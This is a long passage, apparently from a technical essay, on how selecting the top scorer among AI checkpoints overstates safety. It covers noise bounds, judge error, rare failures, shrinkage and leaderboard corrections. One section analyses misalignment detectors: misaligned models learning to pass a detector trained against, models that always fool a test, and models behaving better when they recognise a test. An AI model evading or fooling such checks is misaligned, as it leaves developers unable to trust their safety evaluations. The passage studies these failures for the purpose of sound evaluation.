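Suppose instead that one of the 20 checkpoints is the favourite and the other 19 share the remaining probability equally. The entropy bound is 2.27 points if the favourite wins half of all tests, 1.21 points if it wins 90%, and 0.45 points if it wins 99%. These bounds apply to the average overstatement across all winners, and a winner from the other 19 needs a larger correction. In the 90% case, each of the 19 wins about one test in 190, and its average overstatement when it wins is at most 3.5 points.

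The developer does not know each checkpoint's probability of being selected. Resampling the test items and counting how often each checkpoint scores best gives an estimate, but noise spreads the scores out, so this overstates the current leader's probability. With 20 equally safe checkpoints, the true entropy is ln 20, but resampling would usually give a lower value. The entropy bound is therefore more useful for explaining why optimism is sometimes small than for choosing a safe number to subtract.

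A similar idea applies to the chance of a large overstatement. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines a bound based on the largest factor, F, by which knowing the choice can raise the probability of any set of test results, allowing for exceptions with total probability β. To keep the error probability after selection at δ, the developer must then hold each candidate's error probability before selection to (δ − β)/F.

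When 20 candidates are equally likely to win, F is 20 and β is zero, so a δ of 0.05 becomes 0.0025, as in the union bound. When one candidate wins 99% of tests, the other outcomes can count as exceptions, so F is barely above one and δ becomes 0.04. The margin for a 95% guarantee falls from 3.77 points in the first case to 2.77 in the second.

### Noise that the formula for σ leaves out

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) assumes one answer to each item. Developers often run each item several times, and the repeats are not new items. Wang separates the variance of a single result into a part from the choice of item, V_item, and a part from the randomness of the answer, V_answer. With K answers to each of n items,

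σ² = (V_item + V_answer/K)/n

Suppose a checkpoint answers each of 400 items five times, and 95% of its answers are safe. A developer who counts the answers as 2,000 separate items gets a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. If half the variance is between items and half is between repeated answers to the same item, the correct standard error is 0.84 points, so the bound computed from 0.49 is about 40% too small.

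A model can refuse a harmful request in one answer and help with it in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in word choice). A judge model classed each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew more than one verdict, with an average of 25%. When answers were classed only as safe or unsafe, the average fell to 18% if partial help counted as unsafe and to 11% if it counted as safe.

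The instability grew with temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5% of requests changed verdict between seeds at temperature zero and 24% at temperature one. A test with one answer per item already includes this variation in its standard error if the developer tests at the temperature the system will use. A single test at temperature zero shows little of the variation that users would see at temperature one.

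Ignoring the correlation between results on similar prompts is a more serious omission, even when a checkpoint does not always treat those prompts alike. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation r, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times the formula's value. For groups of ten with r = 0.3, σ rises from 1.09 to 2.10 points, and the bound for 20 checkpoints rises from 2.67 to 5.13.

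*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the usual way of estimating this from data. For every ordered pair of different items in the same group, the developer multiplies the two results' deviations from the overall average. The developer then adds up these products, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error to get the corrected squared standard error. In the paper's simulations, intervals based on this correction were still too narrow when the test was small.

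Small tests can make the bound too small even when the items are not grouped. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 independent items and checked how often intervals based on the normal curve contained the true rate. At 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained it 92.5% of the time. If every item passes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has zero width. A developer who used the formula on a winner with a perfect score would therefore subtract nothing from that score.

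Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which does not collapse in this way, or a Bayesian interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson for pass/fail tests of 15 to 100 items, after simulations in which most bootstrap intervals (those based on resampling the items) were too narrow. These intervals are for one candidate's score, so to cover a winner chosen from N candidates, each candidate's interval must hold with probability 1 − δ/N.

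Differences between training runs count as noise when the developer uses the test to choose a training recipe and then trains a new model. Testing one model on more items will not reduce this noise. If the developer instead releases the checkpoint it tested, any safety gained from a lucky training seed is part of that checkpoint's true safety.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by repeating the same fine-tuning with five seeds and testing each resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. In the setting with the widest reported spread, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

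In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single model's failure rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced this to 1.99 points. Their models failed far more often than the checkpoints in the running example, so these figures may not carry over. As an illustration, a developer choosing among 20 equally good recipes, with one model each and normally distributed errors whose standard error is 3.44 points, would overstate the winner's safety by 6.4 points on average. A bound based on the item formula alone, with 400 items at 95%, would be only 2.67 points.

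The share of the noise that comes from training also varies between recipes. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports 25 measurements of image generators' unsafe-image rate for each of two training sets, from five training seeds and five generation seeds. The training seed accounted for 6% of the variance with one training set and 55% with the other, so a developer can't safely assume that the share measured for one recipe applies to another.

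### Errors of the judge

Judges make some errors at random. Among requests for which a model returned five identical texts, Larsen's judge gave mixed verdicts on 9 of 154 for one model and 1 of 643 for another. If such errors are independent across items, the standard error already includes them, because it is calculated from the judge's recorded passes and failures. The average effect of the errors is the larger problem.

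Let a be the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly fails and m the share of unsafe answers that it wrongly passes. A candidate that is really safe on a share p of items then has an expected score of

s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight published judging methods to the same answers. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, passed 21 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had labelled harmful, and failed 6 of the other 992. With those error rates, a checkpoint that is safe on 95% of items would have an expected score of 96.6%.

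This 1.6-point error is almost as large as the bias from picking the best of 20, but it would be there even with a single candidate, and with a million items the score would still settle at 96.6%. Subtracting the selection bound corrects the winner's score towards 96.6%, which still includes the error, because true safety as defined here includes the judge's mistakes. The bound also doesn't remove any other error common to all candidates, for example if every version behaves better when it recognises a test. Such errors don't change the candidates' ranking but can raise all their scores above a release bar.

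Judges can also be lenient with one model and strict with another. Wan and colleagues compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 under the same automated attack, with 520 answers from each. The table gives the share of answers that each judge counted as safe.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.6% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 96.5% | 92.3% |

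The two automated judges rank the models in opposite orders, while the human labels show little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful answers, mostly responses to requests for misinformation, but only 5 of Llama-2's 22. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The gap between the models remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons with OpenAI Moderation, but not with the HarmBench classifier. The human labels came from one annotator, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

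When the judge's error differs between candidates, picking the top score favours those the judge scores too leniently. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally safe, ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1.09 points, and the judge's leniency varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point. If both are normal and independent, the winner's score is 2.76 points too high on average, with about 1.50 points due to noise and 1.26 to leniency. Adding test items would reduce the noise, but selection would then depend more on leniency, and the average overstatement would never fall below 1.87 points.

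The disagreements are substantial and systematic. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety judges on one dataset and found an agreement of 0.23, where zero is chance and one is perfect. Judges that check whether the model complied diverged from those that match answers to a list of harms. Results also depend on the threshold set for a single judge. With a judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found an attack success rate of 4.6% when ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

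Some judges are too strict. Chang and colleagues' judge put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a check against human labels lowered it to 28%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that an automated judge had already marked as harmful. On a balanced subset of these, other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

That paper corrects the reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This removes false alarms but does not count the harmful answers that the judge passed, which the researchers did not label. The omission is serious for a release decision because missed harm makes a system look safer than it is.

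A random sample of human labels can correct both kinds of mistake. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form takes the judge's average on the unlabelled items and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled ones. This correction is needed even when the judge and humans agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations, better agreement reduced the number of false findings from standard tests on raw pass/fail verdicts, but there were still too many.

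Correcting the scores with human labels also adds noise. Given the HarmBench classifier's error rates, a corrected score based on 400 judged items and 100 further items with human labels has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the developer corrects each of the 20 checkpoints separately, the bound rises from 2.67 to 4.6 points. A single correction for the whole pool would need fewer labels, but it would not remove differences in how leniently the classifier judges each checkpoint.

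### Severe failures that a test rarely shows

Percentage points are the wrong measure of error for rare and severe failures. A model that fails severely on one item in 500 has a (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 37%, chance of showing no failures on 500 independent items. If a developer tests ten such models on separate items, the probability that at least one shows no failures is 1 − 0.63^10, or 99%. That model's score is only 0.2 percentage points too high, but its reported failure rate is zero, and it would fail about 2,000 times in a million similar requests.

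*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same calculation, multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. The predicted number of failures can differ tenfold or more between two models with similar benchmark scores.

A clean record still supports an upper limit on the failure rate. A candidate with failure rate q passes n independent items with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most exp(−qn). If q is larger than ln(N/δ)/n, this probability is below δ/N. By the union bound, the chance that any of the N candidates has such a high failure rate and still shows no failures is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate with a clean record, including the one the developer picks, has a failure rate of at most

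ln(N/δ)/n

For a single model and δ = 0.05, the zero-failure limit is roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). With 500 items, the limit is 0.60% for one model and 1.06% for the best of ten. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 500 takes about 1,500 items without a failure for a single model and about 2,650 for a model chosen from ten.

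Public tests are often smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean record, meaning no harmful responses, on 520 prompts and about a 12% chance on 2,100. If ten such models have independent results, the chance that at least one has a clean record on the larger set is about 73%. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate after a clean record on 2,100 prompts is 0.14% for a single model, and correcting for ten models raises it to 0.25%.

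The limit covers failures of every kind, but only on items from the same source as the test. Even on those items, a developer who has found and fixed some failures may want to know how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats this as the total probability of all failures not yet seen.

A developer can't set a useful limit on that total before testing, because the probability may be spread over so many different failures that testing would find only a small fraction of them. The paper's method instead computes a limit from the results as they arrive and stops testing when the limit falls below a chosen threshold. A developer who ran the procedure on N candidates and released one that passed would still need an error probability of δ/N for each.

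### Heavier tails

If a developer weights failures by the harm they could cause, the scores may have much more extreme noise than pass/fail scores, and the bound then takes a different form.

One possibility is that the sub-Gaussian condition holds only for λ up to some limit 1/b, as it does for the Laplace distribution with suitable σ and b. Statisticians call such noise sub-exponential, and Russo and Zou extend their result to it. The proof of the maximal inequality still works as long as it uses an allowed λ. If the best value, √(2 ln N)/σ, is within the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise the developer has to use λ = 1/b, which gives

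E[M] ≤ b ln N + σ²/(2b)

The bound now grows with ln N itself instead of its square root, so a large pool costs more.

If only the noise's standard deviation σ is known, the bound becomes σ√N. The largest error is at most the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and by Jensen's inequality the average of that square root is at most √(Nσ²). For 20 candidates the bound is 4.5σ, compared with 2.4σ for sub-Gaussian noise, and for 1,000 candidates it is 32σ, compared with 3.7σ.

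The milder figures apply again when the test has enough items. De la Pena and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of equally good candidates, finite variance is enough for the expected maximum to approach its normal value as the number of items, n, grows. If severe failures are rare, however, n has to be large enough for the test to contain many of them.

Suppose an ordinary failure causes 1 unit of harm and happens on 5% of items, while a severe one causes 1,000 units and happens on one item in 10,000. The true average harm is 0.15 units per item, and two thirds of it comes from severe failures. A test of 400 items has a 96% chance of containing no severe failure, in which case its average harm is about 0.05 units per item.

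The maximal inequality holds here for underestimates of harm. Because harm is never negative and exp(−y) is at most 1 − y + y²/2 for y ≥ 0, downward errors in the average are sub-Gaussian, with σ² equal to the average squared harm divided by n. The true σ is 0.5 units, so the bound for 20 candidates is 1.22 units, eight times the harm being measured. If the developer estimates σ from a test without severe failures, the bound is about 0.03 units, much less than the 0.10 units of harm that the test misses.

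Counting severe failures separately and applying the zero-failure limit to them is more informative. With 20 candidates, 400 items and δ = 0.05, observing no severe failures shows only that the severe failure rate is below 1.5%. Lowering this limit to one in 10,000 would require testing each candidate on about 60,000 items without a severe failure.

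## Whether choosing the top scorer still gives a safer system

The top scorer is usually safer than a candidate picked at random, even though its score is too high. In the 20-checkpoint example the choice made no difference, because the checkpoints were equally safe. When true safety varies between checkpoints, a high score reflects both good luck and real safety, and only the real safety lasts after release.

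### Real gain and luck

Suppose that true safety varies across the pool with a normal distribution, whose average is μ and whose standard deviation is s. The noise is also normal, independent of true safety, and has the same σ for every candidate. The scores then have a variance of s² + σ², and the share of it that comes from real differences is

B = s²/(s² + σ²)

The winner's lead over the pool average splits in the same proportion. To see why, predict each candidate's lead in true safety as B times its lead in score, and call the prediction error R:

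R = (truth − μ) − B(score − μ)

The covariance between R and the score is s² − B(s² + σ²), which is zero. For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so R averages zero at every score. The developer chooses by the scores alone, so R averages zero for the winner too. On average, therefore, a share B of the winner's lead is real and the rest comes from noise in the scores.

Write e_N for the average of the largest of N standard normal variables, which is 1.867 for 20 candidates. The winner's score leads the pool average by e_N√(s² + σ²), and this lead has two parts:

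- real gain = e_N s²/√(s² + σ²)
- luck = e_N σ²/√(s² + σ²)

With s equal to one point and σ equal to 1.09 points, B is 46%. The top scorer among 20 candidates then scores about 97.8% on average but is truly safe on about 96.3% of items. Its score is 1.5 points too high, but it is still 1.3 points safer than the average candidate, which is safe on 95% of items. This overestimate is an example of the winner's curse, which writers on AI alignment call regressional Goodhart.

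The table repeats the calculation for other spreads. It ignores the fact that noise is slightly smaller for safer checkpoints.

| Spread of true safety (s), in points | Winner's average score | Winner's average true safety | Average true safety of the safest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| 1.5 | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.8% |

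The difference between the last two columns is the safety the developer loses by not knowing which checkpoint is safest. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls this loss regret and relates it to two kinds of overstatement. When s is one point, the winner's score exceeds its own true safety by 1.50 points and the safest checkpoint's true safety by 0.89 points. The regret is the difference between these, 0.61 points.

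Regret depends only on which candidate the developer picks, so a method that estimates the winner's safety more accurately can still lead to a worse choice. Suppose the developer uses 200 of the 400 items to choose the winner and the other 200 to score it without bias. The winner's true safety then averages 96.0% instead of 96.3%, because the choice uses only half the data. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of product experiments, picking the highest uncorrected average gave the lowest regret whenever the options really differed.

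Testing more candidates increases the winner's real gain in safety and the overstatement in its score by the same proportion. With 100 checkpoints instead of 20, the winner's true safety rises to 96.7%, but the overstatement also rises, to 2.0 points. That test needs 40,000 responses. If the developer instead uses 40,000 responses to test 20 checkpoints on 2,000 items each, the winner's true safety is also 96.7%, but its score is only 0.4 points too high.

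A good choice may still fall short of the release bar. If s is one point and the winner passes 391 of 400 items (97.75%), its expected true safety is 96.3%, but it has about a 36% chance of being below the 96% bar. The real gain is also measured against the pool average, which may be lower than the safety of the system already in use. In a loop where most proposed changes are harmful, the change that scores best may be worse than no change.

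### Subtracting the same amount from every score

The correction from the maximal inequality subtracts 2.67 points from all 20 scores, so their order doesn't change. It can lead the developer to stop a release, but not to choose a different checkpoint.

If every candidate's score is equally noisy, there is usually no reason to choose anything but the top scorer. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that with equally large normal noise in every candidate's score, a higher score never lowers the expected true value, however the true values are distributed. The same holds for pass/fail tests with equal numbers of independent items. Each additional pass raises the odds of a higher true pass rate over a lower one, so the candidate with the most passes has the highest expected safety, provided the developer had no earlier reason to favour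 another.

Whether the higher scorer is better depends on the shape of the noise, though. In a counterexample from Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, the true value is either −1 or +1 and the noise is either −10 or +10. A score of 9 can only come from a true value of −1, and a score of −9 can only come from +1, so a candidate that scores 9 is worse than one that scores −9.

### When some candidates have had less testing

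Developers may test some candidates more than others, for example by running a short test on every checkpoint and a long one on a few favourites. Scores from the short tests are noisier, so they are more likely to be extreme. Suppose a developer tests 19 checkpoints on 1,600 items each and one on only 100, with true safety again varying by one point. The checkpoint with the short test has a 5% chance of being the safest, but it gets the top score about 20% of the time.

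Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score towards the group average, by more where the noise is larger. With σᵢ for the noise in candidate i's score, the formula is

estimate = μ + (score − μ) × s²/(s² + σᵢ²)

Take two candidates from a pool with an average of 95% and a spread of one point:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 100 | 1,600 |
| Safety score | 98.0% | 96.5% |
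| Noise (σᵢ), in points | 2.18 | 0.54 |
| Share of the lead kept | 17% | 77% |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 95.5% | 96.2% |

Candidate B is the better choice, although A has the higher score. Even a perfect score on 100 items would have raised A's estimate to only 95.9%.

When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage changes the safety estimates but not the ranking. It lowers the average winning score from 97.8% to 96.3%, which matches the winner's average true safety. Subtracting the bound of 2.67 points would give a lower estimate, 95.1%, because the bound allows for a pool of equally safe candidates. Shrinkage also needs no separate correction for the number of candidates, because the prediction error R averages zero however many scores the developer compares.

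These advantages depend on knowing μ and s. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler recommended starting from a prior, a distribution of how the true values are likely to vary. Gelman recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* that he, Rogard and Lu independently used the same approach, hierarchical Bayes, in a 2007 paper on decision trees.

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the scores. The average score estimates μ. The variance of the scores estimates s² + σ², so subtracting the known σ² leaves an estimate of s². In the example, the variance of the 20 scores averages 2.19 squared points, of which 1.19 is noise. But with only 20 scores, the estimate of s² is typically off by about 0.7 in either direction. In roughly one pool out of 18, it would be zero or negative, which would suggest that the checkpoints don't differ at all.

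An error in s can change the release decision. For a winner that scored 97.75%, shrinkage gives 95.5% if the developer believes s is half a point and 97.1% if the developer believes it is two points. Only the second estimate clears a 96% bar. A single prior may also be wrong for a pool that mixes different training recipes. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) make the method less sensitive to a poor prior by adding a shrinkage factor specific to each experiment. Their version reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and real product experiments at Meta.

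In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied empirical Bayes to repeated choices between prompts for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, software agents studied past conversations and proposed up to three new prompts, which the researchers tested on users for about 48 hours. The researchers first dropped any prompt that did worse on separate tests of safety and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). From the rest, they chose the prompt with the largest increase in users returning the next day, or kept the current prompt if none beat it.

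The measured gains of the winning prompts added up to a 29.4% relative increase in next-day returns. Shrinkage reduced this estimate to 13.2%, so luck made up more than half of the apparent gain. The rest seems to be real, because the 95% band for the cumulative gain excluded zero from the fifth round on, although only two rounds were convincing on their own. Next-day returns across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because it was not a controlled comparison.

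### Simple rules for unequal noise

A developer who can't estimate the spread of true safety might look for a rule that uses only the scores and their noise. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues study such rules for candidates whose hidden values come from one unknown distribution, and show that picking the top score can fail badly. Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has a one in 1,000 chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Suppose also that about 40 of them have extremely noisy scores and the rest have exact ones. The top score then almost always belongs to one of those 40, and the chosen candidate is worth at most 4 on average. Picking the candidate with the best exact score instead gives an average value of more than 300.

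Another simple rule subtracts a penalty of c × σᵢ from each score and picks the highest result. Applying the maximal inequality to each candidate separately gives this rule with c = √(2 ln N). The rule chooses correctly between candidates A and B above, but it can penalise moderate noise too heavily. Suppose one of 20 checkpoints has an almost exact score of 95% and another scores 97.5% on 400 items. The penalty lowers the second score to 94.8%, so the rule picks the first checkpoint, even though shrinkage would put the second at 96.1%.

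Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that no choice of c avoids such failures in every pool, even if the developer sets c after seeing the scores. Their proof uses an extreme case, a pool of n candidates in which only n^(1/5626) have moderate noise. For even two candidates to have moderate noise, n would need more than 1,600 digits. The proof is therefore no reason to expect the penalty to fail in a pool of 20.

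Their own rule draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the candidates, starting with the least noisy, and picks the top scorer among them. If a share c of the candidates has low enough noise, the true value of the rule's pick is on average at least c²/20 of what someone who knew all the true values would get. The developer only needs to know the order of the noise levels, which for pass/fail tests roughly means knowing which candidates were tested on more items.

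This guarantee is too weak to help much with safety scores. If every checkpoint is safe on 90% to 100% of items, even the worst achieves at least nine tenths of the best possible value. The useful lesson is that developers should not compare very noisy scores directly with precise ones. They can often avoid this by testing every serious candidate on the same number of items before choosing.

### Choosing with a misalignment detector

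Some candidates may also be aligned and others misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. According to an argument from 2025, using a misalignment detector to reject finished models is very different from training a model to pass it. In its hypothetical example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The detector is also easy to fool, since a small change to a misaligned model that fails would let the model pass without making it aligned.

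If the developer trains against the detector by penalising failure, training may make the small change needed to pass. The finished model passes, but the chance that it is aligned may still be only 10%. The developer can instead leave the detector out of training, test each finished model, discard the failures and try another idea at random until a model passes. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

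The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the 10% base rate. With the same detector, a model that passes has a 90% chance of being aligned if the base rate is 50%, but only an 8% chance if it is 1%. At that 1% base rate, the chance falls to 2% if aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones.

The argument also assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes after one failure, the chance is 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that alignment is hard. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a model that passes, whether alignment is easy or hard, so the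 overall chance that the released model is aligned is 10%, no better than without the detector.

A third assumption is that the detector's error rates stay fixed. If the developer uses each failure to adjust the next training run, misaligned models may become better at passing. If their pass rate rose from 10% to 50%, the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall from 50% to 17%. If the detector errs at random, rerunning it on the same model until the model passes would be even worse, because every model would eventually pass.

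A published reply accepts the use of Bayes' rule but disputes the general conclusion. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training against the detector can change both factors on the right. It may make the detector useless, so that every model passes and the second factor falls from 9 to 1. But if the same training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%, the developer still does better than with resampling. The reply suggests this could happen if training encourages good behaviour early, before a model's values have settled and before it is capable enough to fool the detector.

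The reply also points out that resampling costs money. With the original numbers, only 18% of models pass, so a developer needs between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes. The reply recommends using a good detector on cheaper runs to learn which training ideas work, instead of just discarding the failures. Neither side presents measurements of how training against a detector changes the base rate or the error rates, so the numbers show only possible outcomes, which may not be typical.

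### Resampling until a pass and taking the highest score

Resampling until a candidate passes differs from testing N candidates and taking the highest score, although both can overstate safety. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overstatement that arises when someone accepts an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer tests checkpoints one at a time, each truly safe on 95% of items, and stops at the first to score at least 96%. This takes about five attempts on average, and the accepted checkpoint's score averages about 96.5%. The overstatement of about 1.5 points depends on the threshold and the noise but not on the number of attempts, whereas the overstatement from taking the highest of N scores keeps growing as N increases.

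The two methods also differ when a few models can fool the test completely. Suppose that 10% of models are aligned and pass 90% of the time, 89% are misaligned and pass 10% of the time, and the remaining 1% are misaligned but always get a perfect score, which no other model gets. If the developer resamples until a model passes, that model has a 48% chance of being aligned, however many attempts it took. If the developer picks the highest scorer, the chance of picking a model that fools the test is 18% with 20 candidates and 87% with 200.

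A developer who suspects this could choose at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. When the scores contain only ordinary noise, doing so loses some of the real gain. In the pool with a one-point spread, a checkpoint picked at random from those scoring above 96% is truly safe on about 95.9% of items, compared with 96.3% for the top scorer.

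## Evidence from public model rankings

Public rankings of language models also select a winner using noisy scores. Some publish results for every task, so outsiders can estimate how much of the winner's score is due to luck. Xu and colleagues did this for 14 benchmarks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. These rankings measure ability or user preference, not safety. Selection inflates a top score in the same way whatever the score measures, but the size of the effect depends on the test and the pool of models, so the figures below don't transfer directly to safety scores.

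### Estimating the bias by resampling tasks

While the maximal inequality uses only N and σ, Xu and colleagues use the full table of results, with one row per task and one column per model. Their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, imitates the original test by drawing tasks from that table. (In this name N counts tasks, but the formulas here keep n for tasks and N for candidates.) The steps are:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the n in the benchmark, with replacement, so that a task can appear more than once. Keep every model's result on each drawn task.
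2. Score all the models on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/n), because scores on m tasks are noisier than scores on n tasks by a factor of √(n/m).

Treating each model's score on the full benchmark as its true score makes it possible to calculate exactly how much the winner's score is overstated in each sample of tasks. Sampling whole rows, each with every model's result on one task, preserves the models' tendency to fail on the same tasks, a tendency that reduces the bias. Repeating these steps for the model in second or third place gives an adjustment for that rank.

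The ordinary bootstrap sets m equal to n, and it underestimates the bias when models are tied. Suppose the 20 checkpoints are equally safe. Their scores still differ by chance, but the bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true ones. A checkpoint that scored well by chance in the original test therefore wins too many of the resamples. The winner's curse is small when there is a clear favourite, so the estimated bias is too low.

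The earlier formula for splitting a winner's lead into real gain and luck shows how large the shortfall is. In a resample, each checkpoint's score contains its original error, with variance σ², and a new resampling error, with variance σ²n/m. The bootstrap counts only the new error's share of the winner's lead. After the rescaling in step 5, its estimate for equally good candidates with independent normal noise averages

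true optimism / √(1 + m/n)

With m equal to n, the estimate is 71% of the true optimism, or 1.44 points instead of 2.03 for the 20 checkpoints. Xu and colleagues use m = n^0.9 by default. For 400 items, that means drawing 219, which raises the estimate to 80% of the true optimism, or 1.63 points. A much smaller m would bring the estimate close to the true optimism.

However, small resamples can hide real differences between models. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model almost always won, so the true bias was less than 0.01 points. The default method still subtracted 0.18 points, and it subtracted 0.82 points with resamples of 41 tasks.

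The proof that the method works avoids this conflict by assuming the models fall into tiers. Models in the same tier have exactly equal true scores, and a fixed gap separates each tier from the next. As n grows and m/n shrinks, resampling noise far exceeds the chance differences within a tier but not the real gaps between tiers. Xu and colleagues describe the exact ties as an idealisation. They warn that the correction may leave some bias or remove too much when the real differences are about as large as the noise.

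### Results on 14 benchmarks

The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The table shows five of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjustment, in points | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
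| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench (answers to user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

Having few test tasks inflated the top score more than having many models did. Tau2 Airline compares only seven models on 50 tasks, but its adjustment is more than three times that of SWE-bench Verified, which compares 173 models on 500 tasks. This is consistent with the maximal inequality, whose bound grows only slowly with the number of models.

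To form tiers, Xu and colleagues find the range of ranks that covers at least 80% of each model's results across the resamples. Models belong to the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. On SWE-bench Verified, two models tied for first and came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples. The third-placed model came first in 26.4%, so the benchmark barely distinguished the three.

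The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.90 points. This comparison is rough, because luck probably helped the previous record holders too. Still, it suggests many of the announced records were too close to the old ones to show that the new model was better.

### How well the correction worked

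To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They used one half to pick the winner and calculate the correction, and the other half to score the same model again. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. Both figures are larger than they would be for a full benchmark, because halving the tasks increases the bias by a factor of about 1.4.

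The correction's effect varied between benchmarks. It reduced the average error from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7.83 to 3.22 on LiveBench's instruction test, where each half had only 25 tasks. On Tau2 Airline it went too far, turning an overstatement of 4.35 points into an understatement of 1.59.

Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true score. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high afterwards, compared with 0.46 points after the ordinary bootstrap. The root-mean-square error of the winner's score, which includes random error as well as bias, fell less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points. A developer who corrects a single winning score this way should therefore still expect it to be off by a point or more.

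### Comparison with the maximal inequality

On SWE-bench Verified, the maximal inequality gives a much larger figure for selection bias than the bootstrap. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.82 points. For 173 models, √(2 ln N) is 3.21, so the bound is 5.8 points (7.2 with Hoeffding's σ). The bootstrap estimate for first place is 1.12 points. The published 0.90 is lower because the two tied leaders each get the average of the adjustments for first and second place.

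The table shows where most of the difference comes from.

| Calculation | Points |
|---|---|
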